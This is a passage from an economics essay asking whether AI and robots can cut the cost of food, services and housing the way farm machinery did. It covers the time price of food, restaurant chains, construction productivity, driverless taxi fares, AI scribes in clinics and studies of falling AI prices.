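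Two foods from the table show why the methods disagree. A dozen eggs took 1.43 hours of work in 1919 and 0.05 hours in 2024, about 27 times less. A pound of plate beef, a cheap cut, took 0.44 hours and then 0.29, about 1.5 times less. The average of 27 and 1.5 is about 14. But buying both took 1.87 hours of work in 1919 and 0.34 in 2024, only 5.5 times less, because beef fell much less than eggs and now makes up most of the total. The figure of 14 would be right only for someone who still worked as many hours for eggs as in 1919, and so bought 27 times as many.

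The size of the gain also depends on which wage is used. Hourly compensation includes benefits such as health insurance, which workers cannot spend on groceries. The 2019 basket cost about $132, or 5.6 hours of work at $23.50 an hour, roughly the cash wage of American production workers that year. That is a gain of a little under fivefold since 1919. For unskilled workers, Human Progress' *Rising Food Prices* reports a fall from 47 hours to 10, also just under fivefold. Workers on the legal minimum wage need a separate calculation, because governments set that wage and sometimes leave it unchanged for years.

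Even a fivefold gain is very large, but farms produced only part of it. Over the century, the basket's money price rose about 11-fold, consumer prices in general rose about 15-fold, and compensation rose about 80-fold. Food therefore became only about a quarter cheaper relative to other goods. The rest of the fall in its time price came from higher pay, which grew because workers in most industries became more productive. If wages had only kept up with consumer prices, the same basket would still take about 21 hours of work to buy.

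Foods also became cheaper at different rates. Between 1919 and 2024, eggs and hens became more than 20 times cheaper in hours of work, but sirloin steak only 3.2 times and rib roast 1.9 times. Farmers moved chickens into large sheds, where a broiler is ready for slaughter within weeks, but a cow has about one calf a year, and the calf takes more than a year to raise. Econofact's *Does food necessarily become less affordable as prices rise?* (2022) reports that a 20-pound turkey cost almost three hours of median pay in 1980 and an hour and a quarter in 2019, while beef steak became less affordable than in the past.

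Human Progress also reports that its basket took 16% more work to buy in 2024 than in 2019, and blames inflation. It probably overstates the rise, because its compensation figure went up by only 6%, from $34.33 to $36.50, while the average cash pay of American production workers rose by more than a quarter.

### A few per cent a year

Averaged over the whole period, these falls were slow. The table gives the average for each.

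| What fell | Period | Total fall | Average fall per year | Years to halve | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour in a bushel of wheat | 1839 to 1907–11 | 76% | 2.0% | 34 | Parker and Klein |
| Labour in a bushel of corn | 1910–14 to 1982–86 | 98% | 5% | 13 | Alston and Pardey |
| Labour in cotton cloth | 1810 to 2011 | 99.9% | 3.3% | 21 | Bessen |
| Price of broiler chicken, after inflation | 1934 to 1998 | 86% | 3.0% | 23 | Olmstead and Rhode |
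| All inputs per unit of farm output | 1948 to 2023 | 65% | 1.4% | 50 | USDA Economic Research Service |
| Time price of 42 foods | 1919 to 2019 | 86% | 1.9% | 35 | Human Progress |

If the time price of food fell at Altman's pace, halving every two years (29% a year), the whole century's fall would take less than six years. Farming has never come close to that pace. The USDA divides the years since 1948 into 12 periods, and farms' total factor productivity grew fastest from 1979 to 1981, at 4.4% a year.

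Single tasks became cheaper much more suddenly. In *'Mechanization Takes Command'*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2020) used a government survey from the 1890s comparing hand and machine methods of making the same products. Switching to machines cut the time needed by 85%. In an example quoted by Atack, Margo and Rhode (2021), one worker with hand tools could shape and fit one musket stock in a ten-hour day, while three workers dividing the job and using special machines could finish 125 to 150.

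When a machine suddenly makes one task cheaper, the price of the product falls only slowly, for two reasons. First, producers take years to adopt a machine. Cyrus McCormick patented his reaper in 1834, but few farmers used reapers until the 1850s. John Rust patented a successful cotton picker in 1928, and forty years later machines were harvesting 96% of American cotton. Second, each machine does only part of the work. A reaper saved labour at harvest but not in ploughing, and cheap yarn still had to be woven.

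AI may avoid some of the first delay. Farmers had to buy reapers and learn to use them, whereas a company can give millions of customers a better AI model within days. The past rate of a few per cent a year is therefore a poor guide to how quickly translation or routine programming can get cheaper. It is a better guide to physical work, because factories have to build robots one by one, as they did tractors.

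### What shoppers pay for besides farming

Cheap crops do not make meals equally cheap. Farms received 11.8 cents of each dollar Americans spent on domestically produced food in 2024, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Farms received 11.8 cents per dollar spent on domestically produced food* (2026). The other 88.2 cents paid for processing, transport, storage, shops, kitchens and everything else after the farm.

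If farms halved their costs and every business passed on the saving in full, the average food bill would therefore fall by only about 6%:

saving = 0.118 × 0.5 = 0.059

If crops and livestock were free, food spending would fall by about 12%. The saving depends on where people eat. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Farms receive larger share of spending on food at home* (2026) puts the farm share at 18.5 cents of each dollar spent on groceries and 7.1 cents of each dollar spent in restaurants and other places that serve meals. Halving farm costs would therefore cut the grocery bill by about 9% and the restaurant bill by less than 4%.

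Many articles give the farm share as about 16%, which would make the average saving 8%. That figure comes from an older USDA Economic Research Service estimate of 15.9 cents of each food dollar in 2023. The agency replaced its model in March 2026, and the new model puts the 2023 share at 12.1 cents. According to the agency's *Update and Revision History* (2026), the new model no longer counts some farm products twice when one farm sells to another. It also includes soft drinks, bottled water and coffee, which contain little from American farms, but this lowers the 2024 share by only half a cent. The old and new figures are not comparable, so the drop from 16% to 12% does not mean that farmers' share fell by a quarter.

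Some of the fall in the farm share is real, because Americans eat out more. Of the $2.17 trillion they spent on domestically produced food in 2024, $1.27 trillion went on food away from home. Restaurant customers pay for cooking and serving that people who cook for themselves do unpaid. The Human Progress basket, which consists mostly of ingredients, leaves out this part of the bill, which farm machinery does least to make cheaper.

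Pay is the largest part of the food dollar. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Dollar* (2026) attributes 54.1 cents to the wages and benefits of everyone in the supply chain, from farmhands to waiters. If AI and robots did all that work for a tenth of the cost, and every business passed on the saving, the bill would fall by 49 cents in the dollar, about eight times the saving from halving farm costs.

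Most of that saving would come from work after the farm. Restaurants and other caterers pay their staff 44.2 cents of every dollar spent on food away from home. Halving that cost would reduce the price of a meal by 22%, compared with less than 4% from halving farm costs. A further large fall in food prices therefore depends on whether machines can cook, stack shelves, drive and serve as cheaply as they harvest. Even then, the average food bill would not fall much below half its current level, because 46 cents of each dollar in that bill go to owners of buildings, land and companies, to taxes and to imported inputs.

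### Which conditions exist elsewhere

Farmers and mill owners could produce food and cloth far from their buyers because grain and shirts keep well and are easy to ship. Wheat growing moved to western land that suited machines, and sewing moved to countries with low pay. Software work is even easier to deliver, so a firm can provide translation, tax advice or online lessons from anywhere. But a machine that bathes a frail parent or repairs a roof has to go to the customer, and it does no work while it travels or when that customer does not need it.

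Farmers also reorganised the work to suit the machines. They planted in straight rows, and breeders developed tomatoes that could survive mechanical harvesting. Builders can similarly make identical wall panels in a factory, but hospitals must treat patients whose illnesses vary. Supporters of general-purpose robots expect them to cope with variety, so that nobody has to simplify the work first. If they are right, services could become cheap in a different way from food and cloth, and the history of farming would be little help in predicting how fast.

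Competition passed the savings from cheaper production on to buyers. Until the 1930s, American farming was close to the textbook case of many small sellers offering the same product, so farmers could not keep prices up when their costs fell. The price of corn fell from 50 cents a bushel in 1890 to 21 cents in 1896, which ruined some farmers but helped people who bought food. Shops that sell cloth and clothing compete in a similar way. Hospitals, universities and landlords often face less competition, because patients cannot easily compare treatments and cities limit new building. Savings in those industries may therefore raise profits or pay before they lower prices.

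Scarce land limited farming less than one might expect, because better seed and fertiliser let each acre produce more. Taller buildings can similarly provide more floor space on a city plot, but only where planning rules allow them. Governments also helped spread farm technology. From 1862 the United States funded agricultural colleges and research, partly because a farmer who discovers a better method seldom profits when neighbours copy it. By contrast, private companies now do most of the work on advanced AI, and they can charge for it.

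Most of the fall in the time price of food came from rising wages, which depended on farm workers finding other useful work when machines replaced them. Between 1945 and 1960 more than 15 million Americans left farms, and growing industries and services needed many of them. If AI makes food cheaper by replacing people in most kinds of work at once, displaced workers will have fewer other jobs to move to, and cheaper food alone would bring them a much smaller gain than earlier generations had.

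## Whether services and building can follow the factory

Firms can't ship a restaurant meal, a night in hospital or a new roof from a distant factory as they can a shirt, and the abundance and cost-disease views differ on how much this matters. If firms can standardise work they do person by person or site by site, and spread the cost of designing it over millions of customers, services could become cheap, as cloth did. American chains have done this for some services since the 1970s. Builders have tried for at least as long, with much less success.

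### How a chain copies a restaurant

Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg (2023), in *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, argue that American services have had their own industrial revolution. A café cannot supply a whole country from one site, as a carmaker can, but computers and new management methods let a firm run hundreds of branches the same way. The firm pays once to design the method, and each branch then costs less to run.

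Suppose that software for planning shifts and food orders costs a restaurant chain $10 million a year and saves 50 cents a meal. If each restaurant sells 100,000 meals a year, a chain of 100 restaurants saves $5 million and loses money on the software. A chain of 400 saves $20 million. So the largest firms adopt the technology, and their lower costs let them open profitably in towns that were too small before.

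The Cheesecake Factory, one of the paper's examples, develops new dishes in a central kitchen in California. Its cooks teach the recipes to the managers of every restaurant, and the dishes reach all the menus within seven weeks. Between 2003 and 2018 the company grew from 61 restaurants to 214, and its headquarters staff from 140 to 450. The average number of employees per restaurant fell from 233 to 178, perhaps only because newer restaurants are smaller.

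Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg tested the idea on Census Bureau records of private workplaces from 1977 to 2013. They left out schools, farms, mines and government, so the results have no bearing on teaching. They found that:

- The average number of workplaces per firm rose by about 35% in finance and 24% in retail, but by only 2% in manufacturing and in construction.
- Where workplaces per firm grew by an extra 10%, jobs in headquarters and research grew by about an extra 15%, as they would if firms were paying more fixed costs.
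- The largest firms did most of the spreading, and they gained the most ground in small and medium-sized cities.
- The biggest firm in each local industry lost share almost everywhere. Its share of jobs fell by about 35% in the smallest cities and 20% in the largest.

Industries whose firms spread by an extra 10% had about 12% more growth in sales and 8% more growth in jobs. This pattern fits the argument well. Higher productivity would raise sales per worker in this way, but so would higher prices. The records contain neither prices nor profit margins, so they do not show that customers paid less.

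In *New industrial revolution sparked by technology gives power to service, retail, wholesale* (2019), a Princeton press release about an earlier draft, Rossi-Hansberg said that local consumers could enjoy "better, cheaper, and more specialized services". He and Hsieh infer this from where people shop. If customers leave existing businesses for a new branch, the branch must offer them better value. The size of the gain is

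gain to customers = ln(old share ÷ new share) ÷ (σ − 1)

where the shares are those of the existing businesses in local sales, and σ measures how easily customers switch between rival firms. If a new chain cuts the existing businesses' share from 100% to 90%, and σ is 3, as the paper assumes, customers gain as much as they would from a 5.3% fall in prices. If σ were 5, the gain would be 2.6%.

By this method, official statistics missed 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year between 1977 and 2012. The gap was 0.2 points in the largest cities and 1.6 in the smallest, though the paper's introduction gives 1.2 for the smallest. Over 35 years, 0.5 points a year is equivalent to prices about 16% lower than the official ones. Much of that gain comes from having more choice. In this calculation, a family is better off when its town gets its first Thai restaurant, even if no menu price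 falls.

Hospitals can grow into large chains without lowering prices. Chains and networks employed 15% of American hospital workers in 1977 and 62% in 2013, yet health care prices rose much faster than overall consumer prices over most of that time. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg's main hospital example, Steward Health Care, monitored intensive-care patients in all its hospitals from one room near Boston, and it filed for bankruptcy in May 2024.

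### Whether diners paid less

Official statistics also show some services improving quickly. Harvard economist Dani Rodrik lists average labour productivity growth from 2000 to 2024 in *The Quiet Revolution in Services* (Oman Observer, 2026). The last column of the table gives the cumulative growth at each rate.

| Industry | Growth a year | Productivity in 2024 (2000 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 4.4% | 281 |
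| Food service | 3.0% | 203 |
| Retail trade | 2.9% | 199 |
| Accommodation | 2.1% | 165 |
| Manufacturing | 0.2% | 105 |

On these figures, productivity has recently grown faster in services than in factories, the reverse of the usual pattern. The gains in warehouses and shops are the least surprising, because much of the work there is moving goods, which machines and software do well.

Rodrik's figure for food service is doubtful. Goolsbee, Syverson and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Surge of Productivity in U.S. Restaurants*, divided restaurants' sales, adjusted for menu prices, by the number of employees. They found no trend between 1992 and 2019, then a lasting jump of about 15% during the pandemic. Spread over 2000 to 2024, that is 0.6% a year, a fifth of Rodrik's rate. Shorter working weeks cannot explain the gap, since restaurant workers averaged about 25 hours a week throughout.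 Conversable Economist (2025) summarises a US Bureau of Labor Statistics analysis in which accommodation and food services was the main sector where people worked more hours in 2024 than in 1990. That fits slow productivity growth better than a doubling. Rodrik does not name his source, so it is unclear from his column what he measured differently.

Goolsbee and colleagues studied the jump in productivity using mobile phone records from more than 100,000 fast-food restaurants, counting any phone that stayed over four hours as a worker's. Before the pandemic, about half of customers left within ten minutes. By the end of 2022, more than 60% did, probably because they were collecting take-out. Productivity rose most in the restaurants where short visits rose most, and the link is strong enough to account for nearly the whole jump. Larger restaurants and greater market power did not explain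 it.

People who take food home clear their own tables and wash their own dishes, so part of the gain is work that moved from staff to customers. The economist Tyler Cowen considers take-out a loss of quality in *The Curious Surge of Productivity in U.S. Restaurants*, a Marginal Revolution blog post about the paper.

If pay had stayed the same, 15% more sales per worker would have cut the labour cost of a meal by 13%. Labour is well under half of the price of eating out, so the bill would have fallen by only about 4–6%. But restaurants had to raise pay to find staff, and between 2019 and 2024 menu prices rose faster than prices in general. At best, the higher sales per worker kept menu prices from rising even more. Rodrik worries that large chains and platforms will use their power over customers, workers and suppliers to keep the gains, as he thinks Uber and Amazon have done with their workers.

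### Why building has stood still

Construction is a much worse case. Value added is what a firm's own workers and machines add to the materials it buys. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, calculate that value added per US construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. The Richmond Fed's *Five Decades of Decline* puts the fall at more than 30%, over a period when productivity in the whole economy doubled. Goldman Sachs' *Why has productivity in the US construction industry stagnated* gives an average fall of 0.6% a year since 1965. Between 1996 and 2019, construction productivity fell in 16 of the 29 countries for which Goolsbee and Syverson found data.

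Part of the measured fall in construction productivity may come from a faulty price index. To measure output, statisticians divide spending on construction by an index of construction prices, which has risen by 5.5% a year since 1970, against 3.4% for prices in general. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the general index instead, the decline disappeared. If the index counted improvements in the quality of houses as price increases, measured productivity would be too low.

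Goolsbee and Syverson checked homebuilding productivity by counting houses, which needs no price index. American firms completed 2.63 single-family homes per worker each year in the early 1990s, and 2.35 in the five years to 2020. The homes had become larger, so floor area per worker rose by 0.5% a year, but that was only a quarter of the rate of productivity growth in the whole economy.

Other measures show a similar pattern. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, reports that 100 square feet of house took 85 hours of work in 1962 and takes about 86.5 hours today. Potter, an engineer who studies why building is expensive, notes that the comparison is a little unfair to builders because modern houses have more bathrooms, better insulation and stronger frames. The highest estimate in a study by Daniel Garcia and Raven Molloy, cited by the Richmond Fed, is that such improvements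 hid 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year. The claim that construction productivity fell sharply therefore rests on a questionable index, but there is good evidence that productivity has hardly improved.

Building a house takes about as much labor as it did sixty years ago, and that is enough to keep houses expensive. By Potter's figures, a 2,000-square-foot house took 1,700 hours of work in 1962 and takes 1,730 now. If builders earn about as much per hour as the people who buy their houses, buyers must work at least as many hours to pay for that labor as they did in 1962.

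Potter gives several reasons why builders cannot copy the factory:

- Sites differ in slope, soil, climate and earthquake risk, and about 20,000 American authorities issue building permits, with different requirements.
- Americans buy about 15 million cars and 100 billion aluminium cans a year, but only about a million new single-family homes.
- Sections of a house are bulky, so a factory can sell only within about a day's drive.
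- Materials make up about half of construction costs, and factories already produce timber, plasterboard and concrete about as cheaply as anything people make.

Potter does not think that buyers' taste for unusual houses matters much. He also shows that construction costs rose at least as fast as other prices even though builders adopted plasterboard, power tools, ready-made roof trusses and factory-made windows. Each invention saved time on only one of the hundreds of tasks in a job.

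### Houses from factories

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has hoped for industrial housebuilding since the 1960s. In 1968 it concluded that "only … institutional constraints" stood in the way, not technology, design or cost (quoted in Rupnik, 2026). HUD then ran a large programme, Operation Breakthrough, to develop factory methods. More than fifty years later, few Americans live in the kind of housing HUD had in mind.

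Private investment was no more successful. Katerra, where Potter once worked, raised billions of dollars to build housing in factories and went bankrupt, according to Lumafield's podcast episode with Potter, *Why has manufacturing gotten dramatically cheaper for 200 years, and construction hasn't?* Potter explains that moving the work indoors adds costs as well as removing them, because the factory has to make the building in pieces that fit on a lorry, strengthen them to survive the journey, and pay a crew to join them on site.

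Builders buy parts from factories. HUD reports that in 2017 and 2018, 66% of builders used factory-made roof trusses in new detached houses, but under 2% used modules, which are finished sections of a house. A truss is easy to ship and fits almost any house.

One type of factory house is much cheaper. A manufactured home leaves the factory complete, or in two or three large sections, on a steel frame that a lorry can tow. The mortgage company Freddie Mac estimates that it costs nearly 48% less per square foot to build than a house built on site, according to the Reason Foundation's *Reducing barriers to manufactured homes*. Construction is about 60% of the price of a new single-family home, so the same saving on an ordinary house would take about 29% off the price:

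saving = 0.60 × 0.48 = 0.29

Some of the 48% probably reflects plainer homes, and the comparison leaves out land, but it is still far more than makers of modules have achieved. This is probably because manufactured homes follow one federal building code everywhere, so a factory can build the same home for customers in many towns, while modules must meet the code of each place.

Yet manufactured homes were only 9% of the homes that Americans built in 2017. HUD's *An Exploratory Study of Factory Built Homes and Their Implications for Affordability* describes factory-built homes as faster to build and less labour-intensive, but builders have not adopted them widely. Many towns restrict where people can put manufactured homes, and the steel frame helps to keep them associated with trailers. KLCC's *Can factory-made homes solve the housing crisis?* (2026) reports that the Trump administration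 created a task force on manufactured homes in October 2026. Even if it succeeds, the saving of nearly half would happen only once, whereas the price of cloth kept falling for two centuries.

### Regulation or cost disease

The economist Mark Perry popularised a chart of American consumer prices since the late 1990s. It shows the prices of services such as university tuition climbing far above those of factory goods, as Baumol's model predicts. Marc Andreessen of a16z reads the chart as evidence against regulation, in which he includes subsidies and government-provided services. In *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (2019), the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok blame cost disease instead. They argue that health care and education prices have risen steadily for decades, through many policy changes, because these services need many skilled workers whose pay keeps rising.

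For a service that is mostly labour, the two explanations lead to different predictions:

rise in price ≈ rise in pay − rise in output per hour + rise in profit margin

Under cost disease, output per hour hardly changes, so the price rises about as fast as pay. If the price rises faster than pay, cost disease is not the only cause. Providers may be taking larger margins or using more labour for each customer, and rules can cause either.

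Neither account fully explains the cost of schools. American public schools had about 27 pupils for each teacher in the mid-1950s and have about 16 now, so each pupil gets nearly 70% more of a teacher's time. This raises the cost per pupil well beyond what Baumol's argument predicts. Schools hired some of the extra teachers to meet rules on class sizes and special education, and others because richer parents and voters wanted smaller classes.

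Individual prices are better evidence than the chart as a whole. Car repair is lightly regulated compared with medicine, yet it has become more expensive relative to other things, which supports Helland and Tabarrok's cost-disease explanation. But cost disease cannot explain why university textbooks, which are factory goods that need very little labour, were for years among the fastest-rising prices on Perry's chart. Publishers faced little pressure on price because professors choose the book and students pay for it.

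Construction gives the best comparisons, because firms do the same job under different rules. Potter cites a 2023 survey in which a townhouse in San Francisco or New York cost nearly twice as much to build as a detached house in Houston or Dallas. New York's Second Avenue subway cost $2.5 billion a mile, while Berlin dug similar tunnels for $327 million a mile and Barcelona for $243 million. Tunnelling machines are much the same everywhere, so the gap must come mainly from regulation, contracts, management and pay. Among costly rules, Potter cites American requirements for larger lifts and for a second staircase in blocks of flats.

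A team of economists including Leonardo D'Amico and Edward Glaeser argues that land-use rules explain both why costs differ between places and why they fail to fall in any of them. According to the Richmond Fed's summary, the team found that homes started per worker were flat from 1900 to 1940, rose rapidly after the Second World War, and fell after 1970, when local governments were tightening control of land. It became harder to get big projects approved, so developers proposed small ones and building firms stayed small. A small firm spreads the cost of a new machine or method over fewer houses, the reverse of the mechanism Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg describe. The team estimates that construction productivity would be 60% higher if building firms were as large as manufacturers.

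The post-war boom is strong evidence against the view that building, by its nature, cannot improve. The later fall in homes per worker is weaker evidence. Potter notes that new homes grew from around 1,500 square feet to over 2,500, and that renovation has roughly doubled its share of residential construction spending since 1970. Both changes reduce homes per worker even if every builder works as fast as before. Productivity has also stagnated in many countries with different planning systems. Regulation probably explains much of the difference in cost between cities and some of the lost growth, while the nature of the work explains why no country has made building cheap.

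Even the full 60% productivity gain would lower the price of a new home by only about 11%, plus any saving on land from easier planning permission. The gain would cut labour costs by 37.5%, and labour is about half of construction costs, or 30% of the price of a new home.

AI offers a cleaner test of Andreessen's explanation against cost disease than history does, because it changes the amount of labour in a service while the rules stay the same. If AI saves labour and prices fall where sellers compete freely, but not where insurers, licences or permits stand between seller and buyer, that would support Andreessen's explanation. If prices hardly fall anywhere because most of the labour remains, that would support cost disease. Driverless taxis, AI in clinics and robots in housebuilding are early cases.

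### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi removes the largest cost of the ride, the driver's time. The company still has to buy a car full of sensors, charge, clean, repair and insure it, and pay remote staff to help when it gets stuck.

In a hypothetical example, a driver costs $20 an hour and makes two trips an hour, or $10 a trip. A driverless car costs $120,000 more than an ordinary one and lasts five years. If it makes 24 trips a day, the extra equipment costs $2.74 a trip. If it makes six, the equipment costs $10.96 a trip, more than the driver it replaces. A driverless taxi therefore has high fixed costs, like Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg's chains, and is cheap only if it makes many trips a day.

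Before tips, driverless rides in San Francisco have not yet been cheaper than rides with a driver. Obi, an app that compares fares, collected prices for matching rides there in spring 2025. Waymo averaged $20.43, Uber $15.58 and Lyft $14.44, so the driverless ride cost 31% more than Uber and 41% more than Lyft. In a second comparison, from late November 2025 to the start of January 2026, Waymo averaged $19.69, Uber $17.47 and Lyft $15.47. The gap with Uber had shrunk to 13%, mostly because Uber's fares had risen, which may have been due to the holidays. A 15% tip would bring that average Uber fare to about $20.09, slightly more than Waymo's.

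Tesla's rides averaged only $8.17 in the same comparison, but its cars in the San Francisco area had human drivers at the time. The low fare was therefore a way to attract customers and is not evidence of what driverless travel costs.

Waymo had little reason to charge less, because it had a limited number of cars and enough people preferred them to fill them at a premium. Its fares therefore reflected what passengers would pay, not what a trip cost. Cost disease does not explain the premium, because the trips no longer needed a driver, whose productivity improves slowly. Competition would be a better test. If several companies run large driverless fleets in one city and fares stay near the human-driven level, then either the machines are not much cheaper than drivers or the companies are keeping the savings.

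### AI in the clinic

The most widely used AI in American clinics is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Some scribes also suggest billing codes. The doctor still examines the patient, decides on treatment, checks the notes and takes responsibility for them.

In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in late 2025, doctors using one AI scribe spent about a tenth less time on notes than doctors without a scribe, while a rival scribe made no clear difference. Writing notes is only part of a doctor's day, so this saving leaves most of the cost of a visit unchanged.

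Fuller notes can instead raise the bill. American insurers often pay more for complex visits, and the notes are the evidence of how complex a visit was. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, pays roughly $90 for a routine visit by an existing patient and roughly $130 for a more complex one. Suppose fuller notes move two of a doctor's 20 daily patients to the higher rate. The clinic then earns $80 more a day, or $17,600 over 220 working days, for the same treatment.

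Clinics may be entitled to that money, because doctors who are short of time often leave some of their work out of their notes and so bill for too little. But a scribe that records every passing complaint can make an ordinary visit look complicated. Riverside Health, a hospital group in Virginia, reported billing about a tenth more physician work after it adopted a scribe, which could come from more visits, fuller notes or both. Whether or not the extra billing is justified, insurers pay more, and their customers eventually pay through premiums and taxes. Insurers can respond with software that challenges the billing codes, and then both sides spend money on disputes that don't improve anyone's health.

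So a tool that lowers the cost of a visit can raise its price. This supports the half of Andreessen's argument about payment. If patients paid directly and could compare clinics, a faster doctor would have a reason to charge less. This result does not refute Helland and Tabarrok, because a visit still takes the doctor most of the time it did before. A better test would pay clinics a fixed yearly amount per patient, so a clinic that saved time would keep the saving and gain less from longer notes.

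### Robots on the building site

Most construction robots do only one task. HUD lists machines that lay bricks, print walls, weld or paint, and reports that they are expensive at first but can pay for themselves in the long run.

The best-known trial is a development of 100 houses in Georgetown, Texas, by the housebuilder Lennar and the technology company ICON. Large robots printed the walls in layers of concrete. Crews put on the roofs in the ordinary way, and people still did the wiring, plumbing and kitchens. The walls were unusually solid, but the houses were not cheap. Reuters reported in August 2024 that they were selling for between about $450,000 and nearly $600,000.

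Potter's cost shares show how much more robots would have to do. Labour in construction is about 30% of the price of a new home. If robots did a fifth of that labour for a tenth of the cost, the saving would be

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 5.4%

or $27,000 on a $500,000 house. If they did all of it, the saving would be 27%, or $135,000. A general-purpose robot that could move from framing to wiring to tiling would therefore be worth far more to buyers than five machines that each do one job well, provided it cost no more to run.

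Builders would also need permission to use what the robots make. The organisations that write model building codes revise them every three to five years, and states then take years to adopt the changes. The model code took over a decade to allow tall timber buildings, and Potter notes that some states still use versions from 2012 and 2015. Unions sometimes resist methods that reduce their members' work, as plumbers did when builders wanted to replace copper pipe with plastic.

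Cheaper construction lowers prices for buyers only if it leads to more houses. Where land is plentiful and permits are easy to get, a builder who saves $27,000 has to cut the price, because competitors with the same robots will. In a city that allows few new homes, the builder can sell at the old price, and builders will bid against each other for the next plot, so much of the $27,000 will go to the landowner.

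## What AI has done to prices so far

AI has become much cheaper since 2023, but the prices American households pay have kept rising, and in September 2026 they were 3.7% higher than a year earlier. Cheap AI lowers household prices only when firms use it to cut their costs and then charge less. Meanwhile, building the data centres that run it pushes up the prices of chips, batteries and electricity.

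### The price of an answer

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. They compared the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score at different dates over three years, on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

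Roodman and Bye's example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for four hundredths of a cent. They calculate a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year. At their average rate of 13-fold a year, the same question would have cost about two thirds of a cent.

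The cost of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. At first it drops 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, but two years later it drops 32% a quarter, or less than fivefold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, which competitors and better technology then remove. If so, part of the early fall comes from profit margins, which can shrink only so far.

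One reader, Nils Lehr, objected in the comments that AI prices are low partly because investors cover the companies' losses. He is partly right, because customers have not yet paid for all the training and research. But Epoch AI estimates that while GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship, the company's revenue more than covered the cost of running its models.

Other researchers find slower falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a fixed test score falls five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a fall of only about 40% a year, compared with 92% for a 13-fold fall.

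Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, built a price index like those that statistical agencies use. The simplest kind compares each product's price with its price a month earlier. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens, and a rival launches one twice as capable at the same price. The simple index shows no fall because neither price has changed, although a given amount of capability now costs half as much. A hedonic index corrects for this by estimating each month what a fixed level of quality costs.

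Between January 2025 and July 2026, the simple method showed a fall of about 7% a year and Zhu's hedonic index a fall of about 40%, with a 95% range of 10% to 59%. The average list price of models on sale rose, so the whole fall came from better models. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when developers released several strong, cheap models. Zhu found no fall between January and July 2026.

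Much of the gap between 40% and 92% comes from what each method tracks. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of performance, which suits a buyer who needs only last year's quality. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including buyers who pay for the newest models. It also measures the price per token, whereas Roodman and Bye measure the cost of answering a question, and models use different numbers of tokens to answer the same question. These differences may not explain the whole gap, because even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than threshold studies like Epoch's suggest.

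Both estimates rely on test scores. If the questions leaked into newer models' training data, those models look more capable than they are, and the price of capability seems to fall faster than it does. Zhu removed six tests that showed signs of such leaks. The ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated fall in price was much smaller under two of the three statistical methods.

### Cheap answers and finished work

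Buyers do not necessarily spend less when the price of a given answer falls, because they switch to more capable models. According to *The Price of Progress*, the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond has dropped considerably, but the cost of running standard tests on new models has stayed flat or risen. The trend in the cost of reaching a fixed score was unclear on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs that is closer to paid work.

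A service that uses AI has other costs too. Suppose an AI answer costs 30 cents, and a person paid $30 an hour spends two minutes checking it, which costs $1. If the AI's price falls 725-fold, the checked answer goes from $1.30 to about $1, a fall of 23%. Almost all of the remaining price is the checker's time, so no further fall in the price of AI could make the answer noticeably cheaper. The price will fall again only when customers trust the answer without a check or software can do the checking.

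Much office work still needs such checks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test on tasks from Epoch's own staff, in which none of six models met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but could not establish that it had fallen after adjusting for quality. This is weak evidence against Epoch's estimate, because Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from mid-2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's study.

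Spending on AI is too small for the price of AI itself to affect the cost of living much. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, put worldwide revenue from AI applications, models, tools and cloud services at about $72 billion in 2025, less than 0.1% of world output. If all of it had been free, buyers would have saved only that amount. A larger effect on prices has to come from the pay and other costs that AI replaces.

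### Prices in industries that use AI

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates American GDP, has made a first attempt to measure that effect. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, compared 61 private industries. They ranked them by the AI use that firms reported in Census Bureau surveys, and counted the top quarter as AI-intensive. They had AI-use figures only for 19 broad sectors, so industries in the same sector share one score.

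Highfill and Samuels then asked whether prices in AI-intensive industries changed course in 2022 and 2023, compared with 1997 to 2021. Their equation is, in words,

price growth = industry's usual rate + effect of the year + β × (AI-intensive, in 2022 or 2023) + error

The usual rate accounts for lasting differences between industries, such as the long fall in the price of electronics, and the effect of the year accounts for anything that moves all prices together. β is the extra change in AI-intensive industries, which was about −2 percentage points a year. If prices in one of these industries would otherwise have risen by 5% in a year, they rose by about 3%.

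The simple averages differ by more. In 2022 and 2023, prices rose 2.3% a year in AI-intensive industries and 5.6% in the others. β accounts for only about 2 points of that 3.3-point gap, so prices in the AI-intensive industries must already have been rising about a point a year more slowly before 2022.

The BEA's accounts also split each industry's price growth into parts:

price growth = contributions from the prices of labour, capital and purchased inputs − growth in total factor productivity

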